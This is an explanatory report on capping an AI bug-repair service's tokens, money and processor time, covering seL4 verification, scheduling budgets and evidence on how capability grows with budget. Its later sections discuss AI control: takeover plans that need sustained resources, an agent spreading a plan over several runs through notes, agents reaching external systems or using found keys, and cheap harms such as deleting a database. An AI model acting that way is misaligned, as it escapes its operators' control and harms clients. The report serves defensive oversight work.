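A service that uses several vendors has no common spending cap. With a limit of $100 at each of three vendors, it can spend $300 in total. Setting each limit to a third of $100 would cap the total at $100, but a task that needs mostly one vendor would then stop after spending about $33 there. A gateway that holds the keys for all three vendors can keep one ledger for them. That ledger should count money, because the vendors split text into tokens differently and charge different prices. The gateway then has to reserve money for each call at the highest price that could apply, and it needs a current price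 list. Khan's bound holds only if the vendor's prices don't rise above the listed ones during the session.

An account cap is still useful with such a gateway because it also covers calls that a script makes directly with one of the operator's keys.

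## Formally verified kernels and sandboxes

A gateway's ledger and a control group's quota both depend on the operating-system kernel working correctly. A service that takes over the kernel can change its own limits, and a kernel that miscounts will enforce the wrong ones. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a mathematical specification. Unlike testing, it can rule out whole classes of such faults. A few kernels are small enough that people have verified them. The best known is seL4, which researchers in Sydney developed.

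### How much code has to work

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For a memory limit in Linux, it includes the whole kernel, because all kernel code runs with full privileges. For example, a bug in a network driver could let an attacker overwrite the limit.

Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Using a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, he concludes that they contain thousands of faults. This estimate is a little high for any one Linux machine, since much of the Linux code is drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have. But by the same rule, a machine that used only a million lines would still have at least 1,000 bugs.

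seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It is a microkernel, which means that it does only what needs full privileges, such as switching between processes and controlling access to memory. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary processes, so a fault in one of them normally stays inside that process. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, count about 13,000 machine instructions in the version for RISC-V, an open processor design. The GCOS III supervisor had at least 15 times as many.

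The kernel's small size made a proof feasible. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The first proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs are now well over a million lines long. At that rate, a similar proof for Linux is infeasible.

In return, seL4 does very little, and an operator has to add everything else. Some of that software joins the trusted computing base. For a budget to hold, the program that allocates memory and processor time must be correct, but the file system need not be.

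### What the proofs cover

The central proof is of functional correctness. Its developers wrote a specification of what every kernel operation does, then proved that the C code does nothing else:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows.

If no allowed behaviour includes a bad event, the code can't produce that event. The developers finished this proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in their proof language. For some processors, a separate tool also proves that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

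A correct implementation of a bad specification is still bad, so the developers also proved properties of the specification itself. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three:

- Integrity means that an application cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability means that it cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources.
- Confidentiality means that it cannot learn other applications' information without authorisation.

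A run-time monitor can't enforce confidentiality, but a proof can establish it by comparing all possible runs of the kernel.

Which of these properties hold depends on the processor and the settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with announcements from later in 2026. "Time budgets" refers to the variant of seL4 that can limit each thread's processor time.

| Processor | Time budgets | Virtual machines | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
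|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | No | No | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Arm, 32-bit | No | Yes | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| Arm, 64-bit | No | Yes | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2026 |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | No | No | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | No | Proved in 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Intel and AMD, 64-bit | No | No | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

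All of these proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single core, so they would not cover the bug-repair service, which has two. Work on a version with a separate kernel for each core is under way.

An operator who needs Linux programs, as the bug-repair service does for its compilers and tests, can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The kernel then treats all of Linux as an untrusted component. However, no row of the table combines virtual machines with time budgets, so the proofs do not yet cover this setup with per-thread limits on processor time.

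### Assumptions, and where the bugs have been

A proof moves the risk into its assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and the main ones are:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm there are about 340 lines of it, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware.
- The roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a correct first state.
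- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, including its caches.
- No device overwrites the kernel's memory. Many devices can write to memory directly, without going through the processor.

The Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. It promotes seL4, so its report is not independent, but a fault in a kernel used in cars and military aircraft would be hard to hide. The Foundation also quotes independent researchers who spent about six processor-years testing CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find errors that produced wrong code.

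The assumptions behind the proofs have been less reliable. The seL4 Foundation says it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations, and a more serious one was disclosed in 2026. According to the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with enough rights over memory could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had the fault, including verified ones, whose proofs assumed that cache maintenance was correct. The release also fixed a fault, limited to an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors, that let a malicious virtual machine run its own code in the kernel with help from the software managing it.

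seL4 version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the problems. Even so, reviewers have been able to use the proofs to identify the few thousand lines that could be wrong, whereas auditors of Linux have no such list.

### Memory: nothing without a payment

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that a program cannot forge and that gives its holder a right to one particular object, such as a page of memory. Heiser describes how the kernel uses them for memory, and with the bug-repair service's 4 GB it would work like this:

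1. At start-up the kernel keeps memory for its own fixed data and a stack of limited size. It hands capabilities for all the rest to the first process, which acts as resource manager.
2. The manager gives the service capabilities for 4 GB.
3. When the service wants a new thread, the kernel needs somewhere to record the thread's state. The service has to convert a piece of its own 4 GB into that record. The same goes for the tables that describe a new address space.
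4. When the repair ends, the manager revokes the capabilities and can give the memory to the next service.

After start-up, the seL4 kernel never allocates memory for itself, so it cannot run out. Elkaduwe (2007) explained that if a kernel allocates memory from a shared pool, one program's permitted requests can deny service to another. In seL4, a service must provide the memory before the kernel can use it, which closes the gap in Linux's accounting of kernel memory.

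This also limits programs that only start copies of themselves. Each copy uses up more of the service's own 4 GB, until the service can't make another. The limit also covers sub-agents on the same machine, because a service can pass on only the memory it holds.

Elkaduwe pointed out that fixed shares waste memory by leaving it idle when demand varies, as it does with coding agents. The resource manager could lend memory for a test run and take it back afterwards, but this would make the manager more complicated, and it would still have to be correct.

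### Time: a budget in every period

Ordinary seL4 runs threads of the same priority in turn, each for a slice of time, but doesn't cap a thread's total share of the processor. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018) added that cap in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, with aircraft and cars in mind. In an aircraft, for example, a network driver must run often but must not take processor time the flight controls need.

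A scheduling context is an object that holds a budget C and a period T. A thread can run only if it has one, and only while the budget lasts. Once the thread has used C, the kernel sets it aside until more time becomes available. Lyons and colleagues used a rule stricter than a quota that refills at fixed moments:

in any stretch of time no longer than T, the thread runs for at most C.

Suppose a thread's budget C is 10 ms and its period T is 100 ms. Under a quota that refills every 100 ms, the thread could run for the last 10 ms of one period and the first 10 ms of the next, for 20 ms without a break. seL4 prevents this by returning used time in pieces, each only after a full period has passed. If there are too many pieces to track, seL4 discards some of the thread's time, so this limit can only reduce the time the thread gets.

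A longer stretch L divides into L/T periods, rounded up, so the thread's total use is at most

U(L) ≤ ⌈L/T⌉ × C.

In half an hour, or 18,000 periods, the thread can use at most 3 minutes of processor time. As with a Linux quota, a separate limit has to end the work.

The service can create empty scheduling contexts from its own memory, but only the holder of a special capability for a processor core can put time into them. If the operator keeps that capability in the resource manager, the service can't get round the limit by starting more threads. If the operator gives the service three contexts of 10 ms each, the bound becomes 9 minutes.

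Lyons and colleagues also dealt with work that one program does for another. A server program can be set up without processor time of its own. It then runs only on the scheduling context of whichever client has called it, and the kernel counts the server's work against that client's budget. In the earlier example, where an MCP server ran a test suite for an agent, the server's processor time would have come out of the agent's budget.

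When a budget runs out, the kernel can notify a handler program, which may grant extra time, undo the unfinished request or end the client. In one test, a copy of Linux ran an endless program at high priority with a budget of 1 to 10 ms in every 10 ms, while a lower-priority server answered network messages. Up to a budget of 9 ms, the longest delay in the answers matched the Linux budget, which showed that the limit was working. At 10 ms, Linux could use the whole processor, and the delays rose sharply. The extra bookkeeping made calls between programs 1 to 4 per cent slower on an Intel processor and 8 to 21 per cent slower on an Arm one.

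The "meters" in KeyKOS, an earlier capability system, come closer to a cumulative budget for an AI service. A meter gave its holder the right to run for a certain amount of time. Lyons and colleagues rejected meters because they don't guarantee when that time will be available, which makes them useless for flight controls. A one-second delay matters little for a bug repair, though, and its operator wants a limit on total time, which a meter provides. On seL4, a supervisor has to track the total itself by adding up the time each scheduling context has used.

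seL4 has a cruder way of dividing time as well. In the exchange *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS* (Miller, Shapiro and Heiser, 2026), Heiser describes a scheduler above the scheduling contexts that follows a fixed table. An operator could give the service a slot of 10 ms in a table of 100 ms. The slot stays reserved when the service has nothing to do, so an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model would leave most of it idle.

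### Has anyone proved the time budgets correct?

The seL4 variant with scheduling contexts has been verified only for functional correctness and only on 64-bit RISC-V. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed that proof in June 2026. Heiser had written in March that he expected verification of this variant to be complete in 2027. The proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress in July.

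*MCS Extensions*, the seL4 Foundation's documentation for this variant, states that a thread cannot run for more than its budget in each period. (MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less vital tasks share a processor.) Functional correctness means that the C code follows a specification of the scheduler. Guaranteeing the budget limit also requires a theorem that the specified scheduler never gives a thread more than its budget in any interval as long as its period. The Foundation doesn't include such a theorem among its listed results. Tests by Lyons and colleagues suggest that the scheduler has this property, but the June announcement doesn't establish it.

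### How long the kernel itself can take

A second gap concerns the kernel's own running time. seL4 cannot be interrupted during most of its work, so if a thread requests a long operation just before its budget runs out, the timer cannot stop it until the kernel has finished. Lyons and colleagues solve this by checking the budget in advance, much as a gateway does with tokens. On entry, the kernel checks whether the thread has more than 2W left, where W is the longest time any kernel operation can take. If it doesn't, the kernel treats the budget as already spent.

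As with a gateway's reservation, this works only if W really is an upper bound. Finding one is the job of worst-case execution time analysis. An analyst splits the machine code into blocks without branches, works out the longest time tᵢ that block i can take, and looks for the path through the kernel that maximises

Σ tᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the number of times the path runs block i. This requires a limit on every loop and a reliable time for every instruction.

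seL4 had such an analysis in 2011, the first for a kernel of its kind. It no longer applies. The kernel has changed, the old analysis tool lost its maintainers, and Arm stopped publishing instruction times for several years. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* nevertheless describes all kernel operations as having a known time bound. Sillitoe and colleagues, who include Heiser, write that the original analysis has become "completely meaningless" and that seL4 lost its hard real-time guarantees.

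Sillitoe and colleagues have rebuilt the worst-case timing analysis for the RISC-V version of the kernel with time budgets. Their tool analyses the whole kernel in about three hours, solving a problem with 3.1 million variables. But the instruction times are placeholders, and the analysis assumes that every loop runs at most ten times, although a few loops depend on how the operator has set up the system and have no fixed limit. The calculated worst case is 21 million processor cycles, or 21 ms on a 1 GHz processor, about twice the 10 ms budget in the example. Sillitoe and colleagues call this only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the figure is likely to be much lower once they have excluded impossible paths. They expect to have sound instruction times in early 2027.

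A few milliseconds hardly matter in a bug repair, so the analysis is more important to car makers than to the operator of an AI service. But anyone who wants to call the time limit proved needs the analysis, because the largest overshoot can't be calculated without W.

### Isolation is a different property

Many systems described as "formally verified" have proofs about isolation, meaning which data a program can read or change. Isolation doesn't limit the resources a program uses, so a service that can reach nothing outside its own memory may still run at full load for a year. Resource limits don't provide isolation either, since a program limited to three minutes of processor time can still copy a password.

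Three recent lines of work show how the proved property varies:

- Atmosphere (2025) is a microkernel written in Rust by Xiangdong Chen and colleagues. They proved functional correctness with Verus, a tool that leaves much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and needed far less labour than the first seL4 proof. Groups of processes in Atmosphere have memory quotas, so a proof that the code follows its specification can cover a memory limit as well as isolation. It doesn't limit total processor time.
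- The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small part of the software that separates customers' virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Amazon Web Services announced it in December 2025. Its engineers' proofs concern the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine. A customer's machine can satisfy both while running up any bill the customer's account allows.
- In WebAssembly, VeriWasm (2021) checks each compiled program to make sure that it accesses only its own memory and jumps only to permitted places. Jay Bosamiya and colleagues (2022) instead proved that their compiler, vWasm, always produces code confined to its sandbox. An endless loop that touches only its own memory passes both, so a host still needs fuel or a timer.

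Isolation still matters to a budget because the resource guarantee assumes that every use passes through the monitor and that the service cannot alter the monitor's count. Suppose an operator puts the service and the gateway in separate seL4 components and gives the service only one channel, to the gateway. The integrity proof then shows that the service cannot write to the gateway's ledger, and the kernel's control of capabilities ensures that the service has no other channel to the network. A proof about the kernel does not show that the gateway counts correctly.

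### What remains outside the proofs

Hardware can fail or behave in ways that its designers didn't intend. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If one of those bits stores part of a budget, the limit changes even though the kernel has followed its specification.

Accelerators are a more ordinary problem for AI. A graphics processor can read and write main memory directly, and the verified configurations leave out the hardware unit that restricts this access. The Foundation says the drivers for such devices must also be verified for the proofs to apply, but graphics drivers are large and change often. An operator could sensibly run the driver in a virtual machine and use the unverified hardware unit to confine the device, but that confinement would rest on testing and review rather than proof. Scheduling contexts also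 don't count an accelerator's computing time.

A timing channel lets a program learn a secret from how long its own operations take. Sison (2026) reports that tests of Intel-type and Arm processors found state that software could not clear, so it could not close some channels. These leaks weaken confidentiality but do not give a service more processor time, so an operator who cares only about budgets can mostly ignore them.

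A mistake in the set-up is a much more likely cause of failure. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 is not enough to get a verified system, since the user may choose an unverified configuration or give components access that breaks their isolation. If a resource manager hands out 40 GB instead of 4 GB, the kernel will enforce the 40 GB limit. For some configurations, developers can write down the intended distribution of capabilities, and verified start-up software then sets the system up to match. This removes errors in carrying out the intended distribution, but the distribution itself may still be wrong.

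Finally, a verified kernel, like Linux, cannot measure the computation behind a remote model's replies. For a token budget, the trusted computing base includes the vendor's output cap and usage figures, which have no public proof. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, describes the general difficulty: "local correctness does not translate to system reliability."

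### The case for provable safety

Some researchers want to base AI safety as a whole on proofs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* in 2023 that powerful AI should run only on hardware and software proved to meet stated requirements. Their main reason is that a proof doesn't weaken as the system it constrains becomes more capable, because no program can do something mathematically impossible. They also expect AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, which a simple program can then check.

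*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) lists three requirements for such a guarantee: a mathematical model of the world the AI affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, relative to that model.

The objection is to the first two items. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "harms no one", or a model of a hospital or an economy good enough to prove theorems about what an AI's advice will do there. Large trained networks are harder still, because no one can state in advance what each of their billions of numbers is supposed to do. seL4 is a much easier case, and even there the Foundation warns that mathematical proof brings "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". A small example is the cache fault that crashed verified kernels even though the theorem was true.

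This seems right about the broad programme as things stand. It has much less force against resource limits. Consider what Dalrymple and colleagues' three items become when the aim is only to keep a service within a million tokens:

- The model of the world is a list of requests, each with a largest possible cost.
- The specification is one inequality: settled use plus open reservations never exceeds the budget.
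- The verifier has to check that the inequality holds at the start and that no operation of the ledger can break it.

A token limit is probably among the easiest properties of an AI system to specify formally, because a token count is a whole number in a program's memory and everyone agrees on when it is too high. Proving that the limit holds doesn't require a description of the neural network or a theory of harm.

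However, a property that is easy to specify may not be fully provable. The ledger's proof assumes that no call costs more than its reservation, which depends on the vendor, and that no call bypasses the gateway, which depends on where the operator has left the keys. Ethereum's gas was also precisely specified, but attackers defeated its purpose by finding mispriced operations. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about clever programs applies only if the proof's assumptions hold. A more capable service can't break the inequality while they hold, but it may be better at finding one that is false.

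How much an operator should spend on proofs depends on which assumption is weakest. Heiser reports early signs that automatic tools can verify components of a few hundred lines on top of seL4, and the core of a token ledger is about that size. For the bug-repair service, verifying the ledger would probably be a better first step than replacing Linux, because tokens are likely to be the service's main expense and Linux's faults matter mostly if the service or its input is hostile. An operator who runs code from strangers has more reason to start with the kernel.

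## What a resource limit does and does not restrain

A correct ledger, even one with a machine-checked proof, limits only the resources a service uses. Many people want budgets for AI services because they expect that a service with little computation and time can do little harm, but that claim is about effects and needs a separate argument.

### The argument for bounded resources

A common worry about advanced AI rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all benefit from gathering resources, copying themselves and resisting being switched off. Drexler replies that this doesn't hold for every goal. A system whose goal is to finish one task with limited resources and by a certain time gains nothing from a larger computer after the deadline.

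An operator can't check what a service aims at if nobody has inspected it. Drexler's case for controls at a component's boundary leads to an argument that doesn't depend on aims:

1. A plan that would do very great harm, such as taking over many computers and keeping them, needs sustained resources. It takes a long search for a workable plan, many actions, probably many copies of the agent, and weeks of time.
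2. A hard budget for the whole task limits all of these.
3. If the budget is smaller than the least that such a plan needs, the service can't carry it out.

Suppose every model call in the bug-repair service, including a sub-agent's, reads at least 10,000 tokens. A budget of one million tokens then limits the service to fewer than 100 calls, and so to fewer than 100 decisions and fewer than 100 sub-agents. The half-hour limit stops any sub-agents still running. But one decision can launch a script that performs a million operations, and only the limit of 60 processor-minutes restricts how many operations the script can perform.

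The conclusion follows from the premises, but nobody knows the minimum resources a harmful plan needs, and that minimum falls as models improve. The conclusion also depends on the plan fitting within one budget, but a service that can leave notes for its next run may spread a plan over many runs, each with its own budget.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed limits of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a form of "stunting", which means restricting an AI's intellectual abilities or its information, for example by running it on hardware that is slow or short of memory. He argued that a lightly stunted system may still be clever enough to get around the restriction, while a heavily stunted one is useless.

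Bostrom also gave a reason to prefer external limits to bounded goals. A system given the goal of making a million paperclips would always assign some probability to having failed, so it might keep building machinery to recount them. A budget would end the recounting regardless of that remaining probability.

For current agents, Bostrom's dilemma is partly a matter of measurement. Researchers can vary the budget and see which tasks drop out.

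### What $300 buys in mathematics

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics test from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 difficult and significant statements from the unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each attempt ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work.

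GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different set-ups, and solved three more.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Possible under a $300 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Not on these attempts |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
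| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | Not on this attempt |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | Not on this attempt |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original run. The cap did restrain Astra, since it excluded three of the five results. For most of the other problems, money was probably not the main obstacle. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report 172 completed attempts at 56 of them without a single solution. (Some of these attempts may have contained a good idea that the model couldn't afford to write out in Lean, which can take far more work than an ordinary proof.)

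The choice of model also mattered. Under the same cap, Sol solved no problems and Astra solved two, although these numbers are too small to give a rate of progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. An operator who had treated the first results as the limit of what AI could do in mathematics would have been wrong within two months.

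The test also shows how a dollar cap can fail. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's token prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that stopped at a metered $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and removed one solution from Astra's score. The operator of a running service can also correct the accounts later, but can't undo what the service did with the extra money.

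### Capability as a function of tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect of budgets more systematically. Its main measure is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon on computer-security tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

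Twenty times the tokens therefore bought seven times the task length. If H is the horizon, B is the budget and the relation is a power law between those two points, then

H ∝ B^0.65, because 20^0.65 ≈ 7.

To halve the length of task the service can manage, the operator would have to cut its budget to about a third. The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two. AISI has also reported that, without the 2.5-million cap, models passed so many of its tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

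AISI's data give some support to the premise that large tasks need large budgets. Tasks that take people longer required more tokens, even in the successful runs that used the fewest. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no tested model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. As a rough guide, AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour's work at millions and a week's at billions. These round numbers rise more steeply than AISI's fitted curve, so they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. By that guide, the bug-repair service's million tokens would cover at most about an hour of skilled work.

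The effect depends on the field. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a related limit in agents that train other models. On harder tasks, more tokens refined the agents' initial strategy but didn't lead them to a better one. In such cases an operator could cut the budget substantially without making the service much less capable, so the cap would save money but add little safety.

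A cap on each session is weaker still. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems with no known best answer. All four kept improving, but after a while more tokens in the same session helped less than a fresh start would have. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three parallel sessions gave a result 264 Elo points better than using them all in one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons. An operator who limited each session to a third of the tokens, but did not limit the number of sessions, could therefore have made the system more capable.

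### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Tests that hold the token budget constant while the models change give the most direct evidence on token caps. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon of frontier models on its security tasks has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. In a separate test on a simulated company network, AISI gave each model 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed out of 32 rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

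If the power law above also holds at smaller budgets, an operator who adopted each new frontier model would have to cut the token cap about 15-fold a year to keep the horizon constant. A comparison by Epoch AI also suggests that newer models need far fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold over the eight months.

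There are more estimates for dollar caps, and they disagree widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, counting the tokens each model used. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead compared the listed price per token with an estimate of each model's capability.

| Source | What stays the same | Fall in price per year |
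|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | Score on one of six benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | Score | About 5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Score | About 12-fold |
| Zhu, price per token | Estimated capability, across the market | About 40 per cent |
| Zhu, price per token | The model itself | About 7 per cent |

The largest figures don't account for newer models often using more tokens for the same question. Zhu's figures are low partly because they average over the whole market, including models that no careful buyer would choose. A cap loosens as fast as the lowest cost of doing the task falls, so the benchmark costs are the better guide, though they are still uncertain. For software repair, the task closest to the bug-repair service, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a nearly fivefold fall, but they had so few models that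 the data are also consistent with no fall.

As a rough estimate, a fixed dollar cap buys five to ten times as much capability after a year if the operator keeps moving to the best-value model. To hold capability steady, the operator would have to halve the cap every four or five months. The capability available under a fixed token cap may grow faster, perhaps 10- to 15-fold a year, though the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from computer security. A very tight cap doesn't necessarily slow this growth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, limited spending to between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a human would cost, and found that progress at a fixed cost was just as fast.

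These rates apply only when the model changes. If the operator keeps the same model and tools, a million tokens will do as much work next year as they do now, and a dollar cap loosens only as fast as that model's price falls. Zhu also found that the market-wide fall came in steps when new models arrived, with half of it in two months of 2025 and none between January and July 2026. The operator should therefore review the cap whenever the service gets a new model, rather than once a year. Time limits need the same review, since a new model may work faster. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes on computer tasks that took GPT-5.6 Sol 75 minutes.

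A fixed cap does keep a service behind the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The service therefore can't do the most expensive things AI can do at any given time, but within a year or two it may be able to do things the cap once prevented.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

The argument for bounded resources applies to plans that need a lot of computation, but many harmful actions need very little. The bug-repair service could delete a client's database with a command of a dozen tokens, and any budget large enough for a repair would also allow that command.

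Even skilled work can be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at security tasks, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The $300 that Epoch AI allowed for one mathematics problem would pay for about 30 such attempts.

A defender of budgets can reply that they still reduce the number of tries. If an attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, 30 of them succeed at least once with a probability of

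1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 per cent.

If the budget allows only one attempt, the figure stays at 5 per cent. This helps against harm that takes luck or persistence, provided that a single budget covers all the attempts together. It does not prevent an act that works the first time. A budget also restrains only the operator's own service, and somebody who wants to do harm with AI will run a model without one.

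### Work that no meter counts

A budget covers only the machines that the operator meters, but a service can cause work elsewhere. It might rent a server with a key it has found, ask another company's agent to do part of the job, or push a change that makes the client's build system run ten thousand tests. In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents reached external systems during tests, so this gap is not just theoretical.

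This breaks the first of the five premises for a resource guarantee, that every use passes through the monitor. Removing the service's keys and its other network routes is a good way to address this for work done while the service is running, and it has little downside if the task doesn't need the open internet.

A resource limit on a service doesn't cover the work that the service's result causes. For example, a client may run a patch on a thousand machines for ten years. If the patch contains a loop that wastes processor time, the waste can be more than a million times what the repair used, and none of it counts against the repair's budget. The patched program therefore needs its own budget, like any service that another service builds. The limit also doesn't cover the hours people spend acting on a service's bad advice, which no meter can count.

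### Limits that people lift

In Bostrom's dilemma, the operator picks one level of restriction and keeps to it. In practice, when a limit stops too much useful work, people press for exceptions. Bai and colleagues found that the bugs that took the most tokens to repair also varied most in token use from one run to the next. A cap that suits ordinary repairs will therefore stop some honest attempts at the hardest repairs, which may matter most to the client.

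There is little published evidence on how often operators grant such exceptions, but their effect on the bound is easy to calculate. Suppose 5 per cent of repairs get permission to use 20 million tokens instead of one million. The most that an average repair may use becomes

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 million tokens,

so the exceptions nearly double the possible total, and the exempt repairs are the long, unusual ones in which a service has most room to go wrong.

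Drexler describes a slower version of this pressure. He expects whole systems of services to tend to gather resources, even if no single service aims to. Services with larger budgets will often produce better results, and customers will choose them.

A low cap is thus safer only if it stays in force. The operator can keep a fixed reserve for hard cases, like the recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy* but shared by a whole month's repairs. Someone other than the service should approve each use of the reserve, and once it is empty, further exceptions have to wait. Some useful work will be lost this way, and the limit is hard only if the operator accepts that loss.

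### Limits counted in effects

A resource cap limits the use of metered resources, but people usually want to limit a service's effects on money, data, other people and other machines. A cap helps limit harm that requires a lot of computation, but does little to limit other harm. For the bug-repair service, an operator can limit several effects directly.

| Effect to be bounded | Limit that bounds it |
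|---|---|
| Damage to the client's code | Write access to a copy only, with a person approving the merge |
| Money spent on outside services | A payment cap for the whole task |
| Messages to other people | A list of permitted recipients and a maximum number |
| Work on other machines | No network route except through the gateway, and no keys in the sandbox |
| Later behaviour of the patch | Tests before release, and a separate budget for the patched program |

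The gateway can enforce the caps on payments and messages just as it enforces a token budget, by reserving the amount before each payment. The limits on access apply from the first action, without counting anything, so they are the main protection against harm that takes few resources.

Some effects have no such counter. A gateway can limit the service to three messages, but it can't detect whether one of them misleads the client. It can require a patch to pass tests, but a patch that passes them all may still contain a security hole. A person or another program has to judge the content, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

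Resource limits can help with this judgement by keeping the work within what reviewers can handle. If a reviewer can read 20 patches a day with care, the operator can limit the service to 20 repairs a day and cap the length of each patch. Without those limits, a faster model might produce 500 patches, and the reviewer would have to approve most of them unread.
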